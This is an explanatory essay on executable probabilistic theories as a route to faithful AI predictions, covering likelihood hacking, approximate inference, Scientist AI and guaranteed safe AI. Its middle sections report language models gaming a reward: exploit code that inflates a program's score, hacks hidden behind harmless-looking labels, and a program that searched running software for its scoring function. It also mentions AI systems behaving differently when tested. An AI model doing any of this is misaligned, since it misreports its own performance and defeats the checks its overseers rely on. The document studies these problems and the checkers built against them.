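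Havasi and colleagues measured the damage on a dataset of 200 bird species described by 112 features. When they trained a model mainly to name the species, it was right for 82.1% of the images but got every feature right for only 0.1% of them. A single wrong feature counts as a failure, so even 94% accuracy on each feature would give about 0.1% if the errors were independent. But a model restricted to yes-or-no features got every feature right for 68.0% of the images and still named the species correctly for 79.5%.

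The researchers also simulated a person correcting the features, which should improve the predictions. In the models with leakage, the corrections quickly made the predictions worse, because each one erased hidden information that the second stage relied on. This would be a serious problem for a doctor who corrected a wrong symptom and expected a better diagnosis.

An executable theory has one advantage over these models, whose second stage was a trained predictor that could learn to decode whatever the scores contained. Its second stage is readable code, so using leaked information would require a suspicious line such as `if fur > tail`. But training can still distort a network such as `count_cars`. If developers train it only on whether the final answer is right, it can learn to report 25 for any car park that looks full, however many cars are there. Training it on actual counts avoids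 rewarding this shortcut.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leakage is often worth having because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles, and some leakage can make up for the gap. He also argues that corrections can still work if developers train the model to give good answers when a person supplies all the concepts.

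This is a reasonable defence of the models' accuracy and of people's ability to correct them, but it doesn't restore faithfulness, because a user who sees the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, but points out that when concepts are missing, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either.

### When checking the program is enough

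A defender of executable theories can reply that the generator's reasons don't matter, because anyone can check the program itself. Mathematicians accept a valid proof however its author came up with it, and the same should go for code.

The reply works when the standard for the check doesn't come from the generator. Someone can check a meeting schedule against everyone's availability and travel times in a few minutes, even if finding the schedule took much longer. If it meets every requirement, it is a good schedule, even if a model worked it out in its reasoning and pasted it into the code. Amonkar and colleagues accordingly limit their warning about hard-coded answers to cases where nobody validates the output independently. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues' generator writes that a pear has a density of 0.6, a reader can look the number up.

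Checking is not enough when many programs would pass. If 1,024 programs meet every requirement, the generator has ten bits of free choice among them, and the check does not show how it made that choice. In the loan program, for example, requiring at least three years in a job may be defensible, but so is requiring one year, which would have got the applicant the loan. A reviewer who judged the three-year rule on its merits would approve it and never learn about the postcode.

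The bank could prevent this by having the model write the rule before it is given any applications, and applying the same rule to everyone. The model could no longer tailor the rule to one applicant. It could still write one that tends to exclude people from certain postcodes, but the bank could detect that by comparing refusal rates across postcodes.

A successful check also applies only to the program checked. A physicist can check the formula for a falling stone once and use it for years, but a pipeline that writes a new program for every question needs a new check each time. For a simple arithmetic question, doing the sum by hand would be quicker than checking the program.

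## When a program reports a false score for itself

A program's weight in a pool depends on its marginal likelihood, which the program's own code determines. If the code inflates that number, the program has more influence on the combined prediction without fitting the data any better. Karwowski and colleagues call this *likelihood hacking*.

Their definition relies on the fact that the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 1. Let Z(y) be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for data *y*. The program is likelihood hacking if

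Σ Z(y) ≠ 1, summed over every possible dataset *y*

For measurements on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum. Some programs take inputs that they don't predict, such as the heights in the falling-stone program. For these programs, the total has to be 1 for every possible input, because a generator trained to raise its score could exploit even one exception.

### A likelihood of 2.5

Here is program B, the coin with an unknown bias, with one extra line:

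```
def program_B_inflated():
    bias = sample(uniform(0, 1))
    for flip in [1, 1, 1]:
        observe(bernoulli(bias), flip)
    score(log(10))
    return bias
```

The `score` line adds log 10 to every run, which multiplies every weight by ten. The marginal likelihood of three heads rises from 1/4 to 2.5, which can't be a probability. The marginal likelihoods of all eight possible sequences sum to 10.

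If we ignore the length of the extra line for now, the competition with the fair coin changes as follows:

- Program A still ends with 2⁻ᴸ × 1/8.
- The inflated program B ends with 2⁻⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ × 2.5, which is 2⁻ᴸ × 10/8.

Program B's share of the weight rises from 1/2 to 10/11, and the combined prediction rises from 0.65 to about 0.77. Program B's own prediction stays at 4/5 because it is the probability of four heads divided by the probability of three, and the factor of ten cancels.

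The combined prediction is still faithful by construction, because the programs ran exactly as written and a reader could trace the 0.77 back to the `score` line. But the evidence claimed for program B is false. Three heads favour it over program A by a factor of 2, but the reported scores favour it by a factor of 20.

A penalty for length doesn't prevent this. Program C, which had the three flips written into it, gained nothing because each extra bit of fit required an extra bit of code. But at eight bits per character, the bonus `score(1000)` adds only 88 bits of code and improves the reported fit by more than 1,400 bits. Each further zero adds 8 bits and makes the bonus ten times larger.

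### Other ways to break the total

The `score` operation is the most direct way to break the total, but there are others:

| Change to program B | Likelihood of three heads | Total over all eight sequences | Prediction for the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Adds log 10 to the score | 2.5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Adds two copies of the coin's distribution in each `observe` | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |
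| Observes every flip twice | 1/7 | 12/35 | 0.875 |
| Predicts each flip from the flip itself | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |

Observing the flips twice lowers the score here, because it multiplies in the same probabilities again and probabilities are never above 1. It still counts as likelihood hacking, and it makes program B overconfident, as if there had been six heads. With continuous data, observing a reading twice can raise the score, because densities can be above 1. The falling-stone program allows for timing errors of about 0.1 seconds, so a reading that exactly matches its prediction has a density of about 4. Observing that reading twice gives a score of about 16.

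The program in the last row contains `observe(bernoulli(flip), flip)`. It resembles program C, which gives a probability of 1 to three heads and 0 to every other sequence. Program C's probabilities add up to 1, so it overfits without breaking any rule of probability. The program in the last row copies whatever flips it receives, so it gives a probability of 1 to each of the eight sequences without storing any of them.

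Developers usually catch overfitting by scoring a program on data that the generator never saw. This test would expose program C, but a program that adds a bonus to its score or copies its input gets the same advantage on new data.

*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) describes a system that could have this weakness. A coding agent repeatedly improves a Stan model, and file permissions hide the test data from it. But an evaluation script computes the score from log-likelihoods that the agent's own program outputs. Dürr argues that the agent can't game this score with over- or underconfident predictions, which is true if the outputs are the logarithms of real probabilities. The agent doesn't seem to have exploited this weakness, though it wasn't being trained to maximise the score. On the five synthetic datasets, its best model beat the true model's score only once, by 0.003, which Dürr attributes to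 mild overfitting.

### What happened in training

Karwowski and colleagues tested such training on Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and the high-scoring ones become more likely. For each prompt, they flipped a simulated coin of random bias three times, and the model wrote PyMC programs to explain the flips. Each program's reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood it reported. Each training step used about 800 programs, 160 for each of five prompts.

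A program that reports its true score can't score above 0 on this task, because the score is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. The fair-coin model scores −2.1 on any three flips. The researchers capped rewards at 20 to keep the training stable.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential`, PyMC's version of `score` | 804 | 606 |
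| Programs scoring above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs reaching the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

Every five steps, the researchers took 5 to 10 programs and added up each one's likelihoods over all eight possible sequences. By step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run had a total other than 1. The highest rate in any check was 20%, or at most two programs.

All the programs that scored above 3 used `pm.Potential`, often with a harmless-looking label. One contained this line, where `p` is the coin's bias:

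```
pm.Potential('regularisation',
    -10 * pm.math.log(pm.math.abs(p - 0.5) + 1e-6))
```

Regularisation normally discourages extreme values, and this line does favour a bias near one half. But it also multiplies the weight of every run by at least 1,000. Another program used the label "bias_prior" for a term worth 69 points when the bias is 0.001. Someone who skimmed the labels would probably approve both.

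Evidence that training made hacking more common is weaker. Only about 0.3% of valid programs scored above 0. In a separate test of seven untrained models, an automatic classifier flagged 11 of 1,400 programs, or 0.8%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the classifier flagged suspicious code, not high scores, and Qwen3-4B wasn't among the seven models. The use of `pm.Potential` in about 4% of programs suggests an increase, but not every use is a hack, and the prompt had listed it as allowed. One catalogued exploit, which scored 7.6, appeared at step 0, presumably before training had changed the model. With 800 attempts per step, even a rare exploit appears almost immediately, and training can then reinforce it.

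A second experiment shows how far a false score can depart from the quality of the predictions. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote Stan programs for a regression, predicting *y* from *x*. One of them contained this:

```
residual = y - beta * X;
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

In Stan, `target +=` adds a number to the score. This program adds its squared errors, so its score rises as its predictions get worse. It scored 1,842, compared with an average of about −3.

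The reward in this experiment was the increase in log-likelihood from adding one new data point to the training data. A fixed bonus, such as the log 10 in program B, cancels because it appears in the log-likelihood both before and after the point is added. A bonus that grows with each data point, such as the squared errors, still raises the reward.

Even so, the model never came to hack consistently. The share of program groups containing a hack rose slightly over 200 steps, but the trend was not statistically significant. The model's outputs had become so repetitive that only about 5% were distinct. One of its prompts also included an example that scored *y* twice and called this a "high-score pattern", so the model didn't have to find every hack on its own.

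### A language in which the total is always 1

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small probabilistic language that rules out likelihood hacking. It adds three restrictions to an ordinary one:

1. The program must observe each data point exactly once and can't use it for anything beforehand. Afterwards, the data point becomes an ordinary value that the program can use freely.
2. There is no `score` operation.
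3. The program can't add distributions together. It can still mix them, for example by giving each of two distributions half the weight, because a mixture's probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this works, suppose a safe program observes three flips in order. For any fixed bias, the likelihood it reports is

Z(y₁, y₂, y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂)

If we hold the first two flips fixed and add up the results for heads and tails on the third, the last factor sums to 1 and disappears. The second factor and then the first disappear in the same way, leaving a total of 1. Since the total is 1 for every bias, its average over all biases is also 1.

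The full proof extends this argument to every construct in the language. For example, both branches of an `if` statement must observe the same data points, or one branch could skip an observation that would lower the program's score. The condition can depend on a random draw or on a flip the program has already observed, but not on a flip it hasn't observed yet.

A fixed total also makes the score a sound target for training. If a program's total is *M*, its average score on new data is

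average score = constant + log M − KL(truth ‖ program)

where the constant depends only on the data source, and the KL term compares the true distribution with the program's, rescaled to add up to 1. An unsafe program can raise its score by increasing *M*. When *M* has to be 1, the only way to raise the average score is to predict better.

### Checking real programs

The safe language is too simple for practical work, so the researchers built checkers for PyMC and Stan.

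SafePyMC inspects a model before the model runs. It rejects any use of `pm.Potential`, any custom distribution without a guaranteed total probability, and any model that doesn't observe the data it was given. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest program. This test was easy because the researchers chose the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, which got their high scores from `pm.Potential`. In a larger check of 37,339 programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had positive rewards.

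However, a program can hack its score without getting a positive reward. One program from the training runs calculated the chance of heads from the flips themselves, as in the last row of the earlier table. Such a program scores 0, the highest score an honest program could get, and SafePyMC's three rules don't seem to exclude it. Python also lets a program alter its own objects while running, so no check of this kind can be complete.

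SafeStan is stricter. The user names the data to protect, and the checker verifies that the program observes each protected variable exactly once, with a built-in distribution, before using it for anything else. SafeStan also bans `target +=` and requires each parameter to have exactly one prior. These rules would reject the program that copies its input. SafeStan is still a prototype, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover errors such as numerical overflow.

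The researchers also used a lighter version of SafeStan during 12 steps of training, after automatically translating each PyMC program into Stan. It penalised 8 of 4,800 programs, 5 of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. Any program that failed to translate would have kept its reward. Every program translated in this run, but in longer training, a generator could learn to write programs that can't be translated.

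In a separate run, GPT-5.2 judged 9,203 programs and labelled 5 as likelihood hacking. The 3 verdicts with high confidence led to penalties.

Karwowski and colleagues claim in the abstract of the conference version that SafeStan "suppresses" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The best evidence is an audit that found 11 hacks among 961 programs from runs without a checker and none among 218 from the run with SafeStan. Even at the rate found without a checker, 218 programs would contain only two or three hacks, so finding none could easily be luck, and the proof is a better reason to trust the approach.

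A simpler defence is to discard scores that are too good to be true. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) did this on a cloud-scheduling task, where genuine programs reached about 0.01 and suspicious ones exceeded 0.015. One program written by Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the running software for the scoring function so that it could try out solutions and submit the best. For three coin flips, the cutoff would be 0, but continuous data have no natural maximum score. A cutoff also misses any hack that scores below it.

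### What the restrictions cost

To find out how much SafeStan rules out, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, talks and online collections. A language model tried to translate each one, and the researchers ran the originals and the successful translations to confirm that their results matched.

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Works unchanged | 315 | 27% |
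| Needs only mechanical changes | 406 | 35% |
| Needs larger changes | 442 | 38% |

Overall, 62% of the models fit with little or no change. The share was 88% for one statistician's case studies, which are about a quarter of the collection, and 53% for the rest.

The researchers project that two additions would raise the total to 79.5%. One, a built-in operation for mixtures, would cover 40 more models. Stan users currently code mixtures by hand with `target +=`.

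The other addition, which would cover 164 models, is to replace *flat priors*, which give equal weight to every number from minus infinity to infinity. The weights of a flat prior can't add up to 1, so these models have no valid marginal likelihood, and a search that ranks programs by marginal likelihood couldn't use them anyway. Karwowski and colleagues suggest very wide priors instead. That is easy to do, but someone has to choose the width, and the choice affects the score and can change which theory ranks highest. If the falling-stone program drew gravity from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 30, its predictions would barely change once it had a few measurements, but its marginal likelihood would fall by a factor of ten.

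Many of the remaining models calculate a likelihood with their own algorithm, for example to estimate an animal population from repeated captures. These calculations can be valid, but the checker cannot verify them. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026), a guide to testing how far causal conclusions depend on their assumptions, explains that such analyses often need custom terms, which Stan users add with `target +=`. Banning these terms makes sense when a model trained on the score writes the program, but it would needlessly burden a statistician who has no reason to cheat.

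### Misleading scores from valid programs

A program can meet all the restrictions and still get an absurd score on particular data. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes a program that draws a variance at random, including values close to zero, and then observes a measurement of exactly 0 from a normal distribution with that variance. The density at 0 rises as the variance shrinks, and the average density there over all variances is infinite. The density can still integrate to 1 over all possible measurements, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral.

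Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that their safe language allows infinite scores, but consider them harmless because they occur with probability zero. But real measurements are rounded, so an instrument that reads to one decimal place may often record exactly 0.0. Scoring the probability of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 would solve this problem, because that probability can't exceed 1.

A poor model can also have a valid score. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models write probabilistic programs from short descriptions. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong for their data, and ordinary software tests caught none of them. A typical mistake is using a distribution that allows too little variation between counts.

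Simulating data from the fitted program and comparing their spread with that of the real data can catch this. On a benchmark of 200 deliberately flawed programs, a set of such checks found 62% of the flaws without access to a correct program, and 78% when they could also compare the program with a small library of standard models. Comparing simulated and real data wouldn't catch the inflated program B, because adding log 10 to its score doesn't change the data it simulates. Adding up the likelihoods catches program B but not a badly chosen distribution, so a search needs both kinds of check.

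For most programs, all these scores have to be estimated. Karwowski and colleagues warn that when the likelihood can only be approximated, a program could raise its score by exploiting failures of the inference algorithm, and their restrictions don't address this.

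## Approximate inference and the designs of Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

Program B, the coin with an unknown bias, led to integrals that a person can solve by hand, but most theories are harder to compute with. Even when a theory is correct and fits on a page, computing an exact answer to an ordinary question from it can take longer than the age of the universe. We then have to use an approximation, and the choice of approximation determines how much of the guarantee of faithfulness still holds.

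### Why a short theory can be slow to use

A causal theory describes how causes produce effects, so running it forwards usually takes little computation. Someone who sees wet grass and wants to know whether it rained has to run the theory backwards, without knowing about sprinklers, hoses or dew. An exact answer requires adding up the probabilities of every combination of factors the question leaves out. Questions rarely state all the direct causes of their answers. In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues note that the causal rule alone would be enough if they did.

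The earlier lawn program had two possible causes of wet grass, and so four combinations. Here is a larger version:

```
causes = [sample(bernoulli(0.1)) for i in range(30)]
wet = rule(causes)
```

Thirty causes have about a billion combinations, and a computer that handles a billion per second could add them up in about one second. Changing 30 to 100 makes the program one character longer, but the same computer would then need about 40 trillion years. No known shortcut works for every rule, but some rules allow one. If any single cause is enough to wet the grass, the solver only needs the probability that all 30 are absent, which is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

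Bengio and colleagues also give the example of the board game Go. Its nine rules fit on one page of code, but perfect play would require working through far more continuations than any computer can handle. Strong play takes a large neural network, such as the one in AlphaGo. Both players can see the whole board, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible futures rather than from unobserved causes. The effect is similar, because a player can use the rules to check that a move is legal but can't, in practice, use them to work out whether it is the best one.

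The amount of computation needed to use a theory can also affect which theory a system prefers. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to favour approximations that need little computation over exact theories, much as chemists do with quantum physics. A system with limited computing power will tend to underestimate how well a computationally demanding theory fits the data.

For example, suppose one run in a thousand of theory P reproduces the data exactly and the others miss completely, so its marginal likelihood is 1/1,000. Theory C gives the data a probability of 1/2,000 on every run. If the system estimates both marginal likelihoods from 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that no run of theory P reproduces the data. Its estimate is then zero, and it loses to theory C even though it fits the data twice as well.

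A system can sensibly use chemistry to predict how large molecules behave, but its weights then reflect both how well a theory fits and how easily the system can calculate with it. A reader can't tell from a low weight whether the theory fits poorly or is hard to calculate with.

### Sampling from the program

The simplest approximation is the weighted average of many runs. For program B's prediction of 0.8, an estimate from 100 runs is typically off by about 0.02, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.002.

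This works badly when nearly all runs miss the data, as with theory P. A common alternative is *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC). It starts with one guess about the unknowns, then repeatedly proposes a small change and uses the program to score both versions. It always accepts a change that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. In the long run, the share of time it spends near each guess matches that guess's posterior probability.

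Bengio and colleagues object that MCMC can be very slow and inaccurate because it has trouble moving between separate regions of high probability. For example, the noisy Captcha discussed earlier could be read as "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY". A sampler that changes the shape of one letter a little at a time might start at B and never reach R, because the shapes in between are unlikely. It would then assign nearly all the probability to "aG8BPY".

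Even so, anyone can trace that wrong answer to the program, the data, a published procedure, and settings such as the number of steps and the random seed. Rerunning the procedure with the same program, data, and settings gives the same answer, and the generator still influences it only through the program it wrote. The answer is faithful to the program and the sampler together, though it may differ from what the theory implies.

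A neural network can speed up sampling without changing the answer that sampling approaches. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions using a trained network to guide sequential Monte Carlo. The network suggests promising values, and the program weights each one, with a correction for how often the network suggests it. If the network nearly always suggested a bias of 0.3 for the coin, the estimate would take a long time to settle, but it would still approach 0.8 as long as the network sometimes suggested each of the other values.

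### Training a network to answer

*Amortised inference* trains a neural network to answer in the program's place. Take the version of program B that assumes most coins are close to fair, with its bias drawn from `beta(10, 10)`. A developer could train a network on it as follows:

1. The program draws a bias and simulates 21 flips.
2. The network sees the first 20 flips and gives a probability that the last one is heads.
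3. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to what happened.
4. The process repeats with new simulated flips.

The name comes from spreading the computation used in training over all later questions, each of which then takes very little more. A network that did this task perfectly would reproduce the theory's predictions. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theory can supply unlimited training data, so only computing power limits how close the network gets to those predictions.

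Training always stops before the network is perfect. In 10,000 simulated sequences, 20 heads in a row would come up only once or twice. The correct prediction after such a sequence is 0.75, but a network that answered 0.95 would score almost as well on average. Someone who tests a two-headed coin will produce exactly this sequence and get the wrong answer. The 0.95 comes from the network's weights, so no line of the program explains it.

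| Method | What produces the answer | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The program | The answer follows from the program and its input |
| Sampling | The program and a general procedure | The answer also depends on the procedure and its settings |
| Sampling guided by a network | The program, a general procedure and the network's suggestions | The program still weights every suggestion, but bad suggestions can distort a short run |
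| Amortised inference | A trained network | Nothing by construction, so someone has to test whether the network agrees with the program |

### Scientist AI in 2025

The 2025 design for Scientist AI has two components, both neural networks. The first is a *world model*, which generates each causal theory with a probability that should match the theory's posterior weight. A theory is a set of statements, in ordinary or formal language, and a record of which statements directly cause which others. The second is an *inference machine*, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. It trains on cases simulated from the theories and can also use real data.

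Bengio and colleagues separate learning how the world works from learning to answer every question about it, because they expect the first to take much less real data. AlphaGo became better than any human partly because it could train on games generated from the rules rather than only imitate experts. Simulated cases can also cover dangerous situations that rarely appear in real data.

However, the two components are not fully separate. Weighting a theory requires the probability that the theory gives to the data, which often takes too much computation to find exactly, so Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate it. If the inference machine handles a theory badly, it can give wrong answers about that theory and also cause the system to reject it.

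The theories should be readable, but Bengio and colleagues say that the answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on quick intuition, which the physicist may not be able to put into words. Users could ask the system for increasingly detailed explanations, which would have to be consistent with one another. But consistent explanations can still leave out how the network reached its answer, as language models' self-explanations can.

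LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". In the 2025 design, that description fits the theories better than the predictions.

This gap also affects the case for safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that the preference for short theories would count against a theory with a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take extra bits to describe. But that preference applies to the theories, not to the network that answers the questions. For the network, they argue that limited compute discourages any calculation that doesn't improve its predictions. This is plausible, but nobody could confirm it by reading the theories.

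The methods for generating theories also need much more development. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have only tried them on short theories about specific domains, with networks much smaller than leading AI models. In the short term, they plan to fine-tune an existing model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it to screen users' requests to other AI systems.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

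In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of the design. Its central component is the *Predictor*, a neural network that estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or a model called the *Explainer* can first propose other statements that might help. The system then averages the Predictor's answers over the possible truth values of those statements.

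Suppose the grass is wet and someone asks whether it rained. The lawn program with two causes gives an exact answer of about 0.45. The Explainer might propose the statement "the sprinkler was on", and an accurate Predictor would then make three judgements:

- Given the wet grass, the sprinkler was on with probability 0.682.
- If the sprinkler was on, it rained with probability 0.2.
- If the sprinkler was off, it certainly rained.

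The average is 0.682 × 0.2 + 0.318 × 1, which is again about 0.45. The real system would approximate this by repeatedly sampling whether the sprinkler was on and averaging the results.

This is more informative than an ordinary self-explanation, because the statement about the sprinkler helped determine the answer and anyone can check the sum. But the three probabilities still come from a network. If the Predictor wrongly gave the sprinkler a probability of 0.9, the answer would fall to 0.28. A user could see that the sprinkler's probability had lowered the answer, but not why the Predictor had set it so high.

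Bengio and colleagues state that the Explainer isn't an independent source of truth. It only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor judges whether they are true. When a solver tests a program against data, the result can contradict the network that wrote the program. The Predictor has no outside check when it answers a question, so one mistaken belief can distort both the answer and the reasons for it. Comparing its direct answer with the averaged one would help a little, because a coherent Predictor would give 0.45 both ways. A large gap would show that something is wrong, but not which answer to trust.

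The 2026 design also changes the training data, with the aim of making the Predictor predict what is true instead of imitating what people say. Most sources enter the data as claims that somebody made, and the Predictor separately estimates whether each claim is true. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor could treat it as true that the society said this while giving the claim itself a probability close to zero.

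Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor "honest", meaning that it is designed to match the posterior without taking into account the effects of its answers. Honesty differs from faithfulness, because an honest probability can still come from a calculation nobody can follow.

Their argument for accuracy covers most questions, but not all. They count an answer as overconfident if, for example, the Predictor gives more than 95% probability to something whose exact posterior probability is below 90%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use, the share of its answers that are overconfident approaches zero. But they accept that after any finite amount of training, it may still be overconfident about rare questions. All of this is theoretical so far. For instance, the paper specifies what the preparation of the training data must achieve but gives no complete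 algorithm for it.

Neither version of Scientist AI is entirely an executable theory. In the 2025 version, the theories could be programs, but a neural network produces the answers to questions. In the 2026 version, ordinary code can average the Predictor's probabilities and block an output if its estimated risk is too high, but those probabilities come from a neural network.

### Proving that an AI system is safe in a model

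Guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, uses an explicit theory for a different purpose. It has three components:

- A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

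The AI system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof concerns its behaviour, not its reasons.

Suppose a network chooses the height from which a drone drops parcels, and under the specification no parcel may land faster than 10 metres per second. The world model uses the same physics as the falling-stone program, so a parcel lands at a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × height), which is within the limit for heights up to 5.1 metres. If a line of ordinary code caps the network's choice at 5 metres, the verifier can prove that every parcel lands at 9.9 metres per second or less, whatever input the network receives.

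But the proof is only about the model, which assumes that the drone is hovering. If the drone is descending at 3 metres per second when it drops a parcel from 5 metres, the parcel lands at 10.3 metres per second, which is too fast, even though the proof contains no mistake.

A more cautious model could allow any descent speed from 0 to 3 metres per second, without saying how likely each one is. The verifier would then have to prove that the drop is safe at all of these speeds, which would lower the cap to 4.6 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because they doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Such a model can also avoid the enormous summations that make exact answers take so much computation, since a bound on the worst case may be enough. But the drone then has to fly lower than it usually needs to.

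Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which is no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. They put a trained simulator that nobody can read at level 1. They think probabilistic programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and that the main challenge would be making them accurate.

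"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 and requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A sampling method that would cover every possible input if it ran forever reaches only level 6. Level 8 requires knowing how much the method has covered after a finite time.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee that a proof gives about reality. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a property proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, a proof over 1,000 steps guarantees only that the property holds with probability at least about 37%.

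One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues make the good point that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue, less convincingly, that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI system might plan with a learned model that is accurate but that nobody can read or prove anything about.

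### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple designed a research programme around this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could work with mathematical guarantees of safety in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

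The programme has since changed direction because general AI models improved faster than expected. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that better tools for those models now seemed a better investment than specialised AI systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that it moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

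It is due to finish at the end of 2027. The work on tools was fully funded by May 2026, and ARIA is accepting proposals for its current funding round until 31 October 2026.

Cybersecurity is a promising place to start because engineers have already specified much of how computers and programming languages behave. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Theories about the natural world are harder to verify. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent.

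The tools are also meant to support *neural certificates*, which use a network without having to trust it. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. A network could search for such a quantity to show that an AI controller keeps a power grid stable. A small, trusted program then checks the proposed certificate and rejects it if it is wrong. Checking a certificate takes much less computation than finding one. Amortised inference usually lacks this advantage, because checking a probability can take as much computation as calculating it.

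### Checking a sample of a network's answers

If running the program on every question is impractical, a developer could still run it on some of them and compare the results with the network's answers. This is an advantage of having an explicit theory, since researchers who test a language model's self-explanations have no correct explanations to compare them with.

If the developer picks 1,000 questions at random and the network's answers are all close enough to the program's, the developer can be 95% confident that the network gets no more than about 0.3% of such questions wrong. With 3,000 successful checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. The developer can also train the network further on any errors they find. Such testing may well be good enough if each mistake does little harm and the questions don't change much over time.

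But a sample is likely to miss rare mistakes. If an error affects one question in 100,000, then 1,000 random checks have a 99% chance of missing it, and a system that answers ten million questions would make it about 100 times. People who want to misuse the system may also look for questions that trigger these mistakes.

The questions can change too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million test miles safely. If other drivers later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the test results may no longer apply.

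The hardest questions may be impossible to check. In Go, for example, a solver can work out the best move near the end of a game but not at the beginning. A sample limited to questions the solver can handle would therefore provide little evidence of how well the network does on the questions for which it is most needed.

An AI system could also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing has trouble ruling this out. Checking a random sample of real questions after the network has answered them would help, because the network could not predict which ones the developer will pick. But the check may come too late if someone has already acted on a wrong answer.

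For decisions with serious consequences, it is therefore better to run the program every time if that is feasible. If it isn't, Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating how far off the network might be and leaving a margin for error. If the highest acceptable probability of harm is 1% and the network's estimate is 0.8%, give or take 0.5 points, the system should reject the action. But that margin usually also has to be estimated from a sample of checked answers, so it may be too small for an unusual question.

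## What can be written as a readable program, and at what cost in accuracy

Running the program on every important question helps only if the program is accurate enough to rely on. A one-line formula is enough to predict how long a stone takes to fall. For some tasks, the only accurate programs anyone has found are neural networks, and running one doesn't give people a theory they can read.

The question of whether code is "expressive" enough for a theory combines three questions: whether any program can state the theory, whether a short program can, and whether a person can understand the program. Python and other general-purpose languages can state every theory that a computer can calculate with, including everything a neural network does, so the difficulties are keeping the program short and readable.

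### Recognising a face

Here is a program that decides whether two photos show the same person:

```
def same_person(photo_1, photo_2):
    a = describe(photo_1, weights)
    b = describe(photo_2, weights)
    return distance(a, b) < 0.6
```

The `describe` function can be a few dozen lines that repeatedly multiply and add numbers. But `weights` is a list of millions of numbers learned in training. Ten million of them, at eight characters each, would fill about 27,000 printed pages. A reader could check any single multiplication without learning why two photos match.

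Nobody knows a short set of rules that works as well for recognising faces or judging tone of voice. The distance between someone's eyes looks smaller when they turn their head, and a rule that corrects for this still has to deal with shadows, glasses and ageing. "Great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic, depending on the speaker's usual pitch, their accent and what has just happened. People make both judgements easily but can't fully explain how.

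A shorter program isn't always easier to understand. A bilingual dictionary written as code would be very long, but anyone could look up an entry and correct it. A few hundred lines of code can train a face recogniser from labelled photos. A programmer could understand every line and still not know how the trained network tells two sisters apart.

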